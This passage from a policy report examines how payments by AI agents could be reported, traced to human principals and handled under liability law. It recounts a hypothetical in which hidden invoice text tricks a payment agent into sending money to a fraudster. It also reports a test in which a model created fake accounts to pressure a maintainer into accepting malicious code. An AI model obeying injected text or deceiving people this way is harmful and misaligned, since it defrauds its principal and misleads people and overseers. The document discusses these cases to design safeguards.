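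The owner could do this with an openly available model, which anyone can download. Its maker does not know who is using it, so governments have no supplier they can order to report. Account reporting has no comparable gap, because a bank account cannot exist without a bank.

Payments can often be reported even when the supplier is missing. If the agent pays from the furniture maker's bank account, the bank knows its customer and can report the payments whichever model the agent uses. This is another reason to place the duty on the firm that holds the money, wherever there is one. The problem becomes serious when the agent also pays from a self-hosted wallet, because then no firm has records of either the model or the money.

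Where there is no such firm, a supervisor could try to trace the computer. One participant at Clifford Chance's roundtable thought that questions of identity would ultimately depend on who owns the hardware. The company running a data centre could help identify the operator of a large group of agents, but it does not normally see what they buy, and a small agent may run on a computer its user already owns.

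### Reports that nobody can match or use

The Danish tax agency could match only about two-thirds of the reports on individuals it received from abroad, and agents would be harder to match. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), agent platforms and security products increasingly issue their own identifiers in different formats. A bank, a card network and a software platform might report one agent under three identifiers, and a supervisor could mistake it for three agents. Participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable feared that competing KYA schemes would divide the market in this way.

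Filing the reports under the principal's number would avoid this confusion, and one design discussed at the roundtable would help banks find the principal. A person would sign a digital credential for an agent, and the agent would present it with each payment. Banks could then trace the payment to that person, even if the agent existed for only a few seconds. The technology exists, but few firms use it yet, and a common format for credentials would not correct a false name.

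Someone must also act on the reports, and the IRS seldom acted on its FATCA data. A supervisor for AI agents could easily receive more cases than its staff can handle, so starting with a high reporting threshold might achieve more than starting with a low one.

### How the losses multiply

The gaps compound, even if each may look tolerable by itself, because a report is useful only if it avoids all of them. In an invented example, agents spend $100, of which $80 passes through firms that must report. Those firms recognise 70% of the $80 as agent spending, which leaves $56, and can tie 60% of the $56 to a real person, which leaves $33.60.

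0.80 × 0.70 × 0.60 ≈ 0.34

The supervisor would receive a usable report on only about 34% of agents' spending, even though each step succeeded more often than it failed. If the match rate were 68%, as it is for Danish reports on individuals, the supervisor could match only about 23% of agents' spending to its own records.

Improving the weakest step would help most. The table shows the effect of raising one step to 90% and leaving the others unchanged.

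| Step raised to 90% | Share of spending with a usable report |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Payments through reporting firms, from 80% | 38% |
| Payments recognised as an agent's, from 70% | 43% |
| Payments tied to a real person, from 60% | 50% |

The calculation treats each percentage as a share of what passed the previous step. If a survey had instead measured each one separately across all spending, the result would depend on how the failures overlapped. As much as 60% of spending could have a usable report if the same payments tended to fail at every step, or as little as 10% if different payments failed at each step.

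The reports would probably cover much less than 34% of harmful spending, because a fraudster has more reason than a furniture maker to avoid labels and firms that report.

### Payments that settle before anyone reads a report

Stolen money, unlike a taxpayer, may be gone within minutes. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from a British security think tank, describes a hypothetical very small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent sends the money there. The owner did not click on a bad link or approve the payment.

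Participants at Clifford Chance's roundtable warned that one such trick could work on thousands of agents at once if they share a weakness. If 5,000 businesses each lost £900 in the same minute, the total would be £4.5 million. A quarterly report might not reveal the losses for three months, and even an immediate alert would come too late to reverse payments that had already become final.

Only controls that act before settlement could prevent such losses. They include the "kill switches" that Davidovic and Tourpe favour and limits on the agent's payments. The limits have to match the risk, and the £1,000 limit in RUSI's example did not help because the false invoice was below it. A rule that allowed payments only to bank details the owner had already verified would have stopped the fraud. This rule would be less convenient for the business, since the agent could not pay a new supplier until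 someone had checked the details.

Waiting for human approval can also cause financial problems. Davidovic and Tourpe cite a Bank of England warning that when a company plans its payments as a whole, delaying one may leave it short of cash elsewhere or weaken its protection against price changes. Automatic limits avoid this delay. On a blockchain, they are also hard to tamper with, but Mao and colleagues note that changing them takes time and requires a fee.

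Limits on individual agents cannot prevent harm that arises from many agents acting alike. If false news led thousands of agents to sell the same asset, each could stay within its limits while the price collapsed. For this risk, Mao and colleagues recommend "circuit breakers", which pause trading across a whole market. These would also stop honest traders, so they suit emergencies better than everyday fraud.

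### Agents that misstate who they are

Banks are used to customers who lie, but an agent might give a false identity without its principal's knowledge. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created fake accounts during a cybersecurity test to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, although no real-world harm resulted. The incident is a good reason not to rely on an agent's description of itself, but it does not show that an agent could deceive a bank in the same way, because opening an online account is usually much easier than passing a bank's identity checks.

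This weakness could be worse than false self-certification by a bank customer. The threat of a fine may stop a customer from lying about where they live, but it has less effect on a principal who does not know that the agent is lying. It may still encourage the principal to supervise the agent more closely.

The best remedy is for someone other than the agent to identify the principal. A bank could verify the principal's identity and issue a credential, and separate software that the agent cannot alter could attach it to each payment. An agent that claimed to be someone else would then lack the matching credential. An agent could still find and use another person's valid credential, so the bank would also need a way to cancel credentials quickly.

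### A penalty for staying outside the system

Governments could put FATCA-like pressure on operators and wallet providers by denying them something they need. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has raised the concern that companies run by algorithms would move to the least regulated countries. *How to Count AIs* replies that governments could impose conditions on access to American markets and computing power, which these companies would find hard to give up.

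This threat would work best on large operators. A company whose agents book hotels for Americans could not easily give up American card payments, but someone running a single agent that earns and spends stablecoins may need nothing from the firms applying the penalty. The threat would also be much weaker without the participation of the United States, which has been urging other governments to regulate AI lightly. As with FATCA, the threat would give firms a reason to join without ensuring that their reports were accurate.

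A penalty could also burden the wrong companies. Participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable worried that if regulators can reach only financial institutions, these will bear most of the compliance costs while the companies that build wallets and payment protocols remain unregulated. Banks would have even more to do if they had to identify and penalise outsiders. A government could reduce this burden by requiring large cloud companies and operators to make some of the checks.

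### Whether present law is enough

Some lawyers see little need for new duties, because the law already holds people responsible for their software. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published its final statement on harm caused by AI on 7 July 2026. According to Freshfields, the taskforce reasons that an AI system cannot be liable because it is not a legal person, so responsibility must fall on people and companies. The taskforce concludes that English law can generally deal with such harm without a special regime. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists contract, negligence, product liability and misrepresentation among the existing remedies.

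Participants at Clifford Chance's roundtable took a similar view of consumer payments made under a clear mandate. They thought Britain's existing rules on payment initiation would require the agent's operator to be a regulated firm or work through one.

Unlike reporting, liability on the principal does not depend on whether anyone has labelled the agent. If the furniture maker's agent orders 400 oak boards with an ordinary company card, the furniture maker will normally owe the price, even if the supplier thought a person had placed the order. Concealing the agent would not remove the debt, so the owner has a reason to set sensible limits on the agent and keep records.

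The taskforce's conclusion covers only part of the problem, however, because *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues) deals with harm that nobody caused deliberately. When a fraudster uses an agent on purpose, there may be little doubt about who is legally liable, but finding that person is difficult.

*How to Count AIs* points out that the principal may be abroad, dead, unable to pay or hard to find. Anyone who uses agents, even without intending harm, has some reason to prefer that harmful actions be hard to trace. When they are hard to trace, principals have less incentive to take care. Suppose an agent will cause $1 million of harm unless its principal pays $500,000 for a safeguard, and victims have a 34% chance of tracing the principal. Without the safeguard, the principal would pay an average of $340,000 in damages, which is less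 than the safeguard costs.

Courts could award higher damages to make up for the cases that escape, but in this example the damages would have to be almost three times the harm, which many principals could not pay. Participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable suggested requiring insurance, or money pledged in advance, for larger transactions. This would help victims of registered agents, but an operator who avoids registration would probably avoid the insurance too.

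A principal can also be liable when it is the victim. In RUSI's invoice example, British law offers the business two routes to a refund, but neither clearly applies. Banks must refund unauthorised payments, but the bank could argue that the owner consented in advance by setting up the agent. The rules on reimbursing fraud victims also cover very small businesses, but they refer to deceiving "a consumer", so it is unclear whether they apply when the fraudster deceives software.

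Lawmakers could make the principal liable to outsiders, then let the principal recover the loss from whoever was at fault. If the furniture maker's agent damaged another company's systems, that company would have one party to sue, and the furniture maker could recover its loss from an operator at fault. Mao and colleagues warn that without clear rules, responsibility may be spread so widely among model makers, developers and operators that none of them has enough reason to invest in security. Lawmakers would still have to decide how banks, operators and principals should share a loss when all had taken reasonable care.

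*How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, proposes a larger change, a new kind of company called the "algorithmic corporation" that humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property and make contracts, and victims could sue it. It could act only by using a digital certificate that leads back to its owners. Eventually, the law would require agents that deal with the public to act through such companies.

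A victim could then claim the company's assets even if no human had been careless. But the victim could recover no more than the company owned, and an agent whose operator ignored the law would have no certificate. The three also cite the American law requiring companies to report their owners as a precedent for identifying the humans behind these companies, although the Treasury no longer applies that duty to American companies.

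Existing law may well be enough for disputes between a known buyer and a known seller, who would gain little from a report to a supervisor. The case for a new duty is stronger when the victim does not know whom to sue, but even then the duty could be narrower than regular reporting. A firm that lets software spend a customer's money could be required to record who is responsible for that software and give the name to a court or an investigator with good reason to ask. This would make liability easier to enforce, although, like exchange on request, it would not reveal misuse that nobody had noticed.
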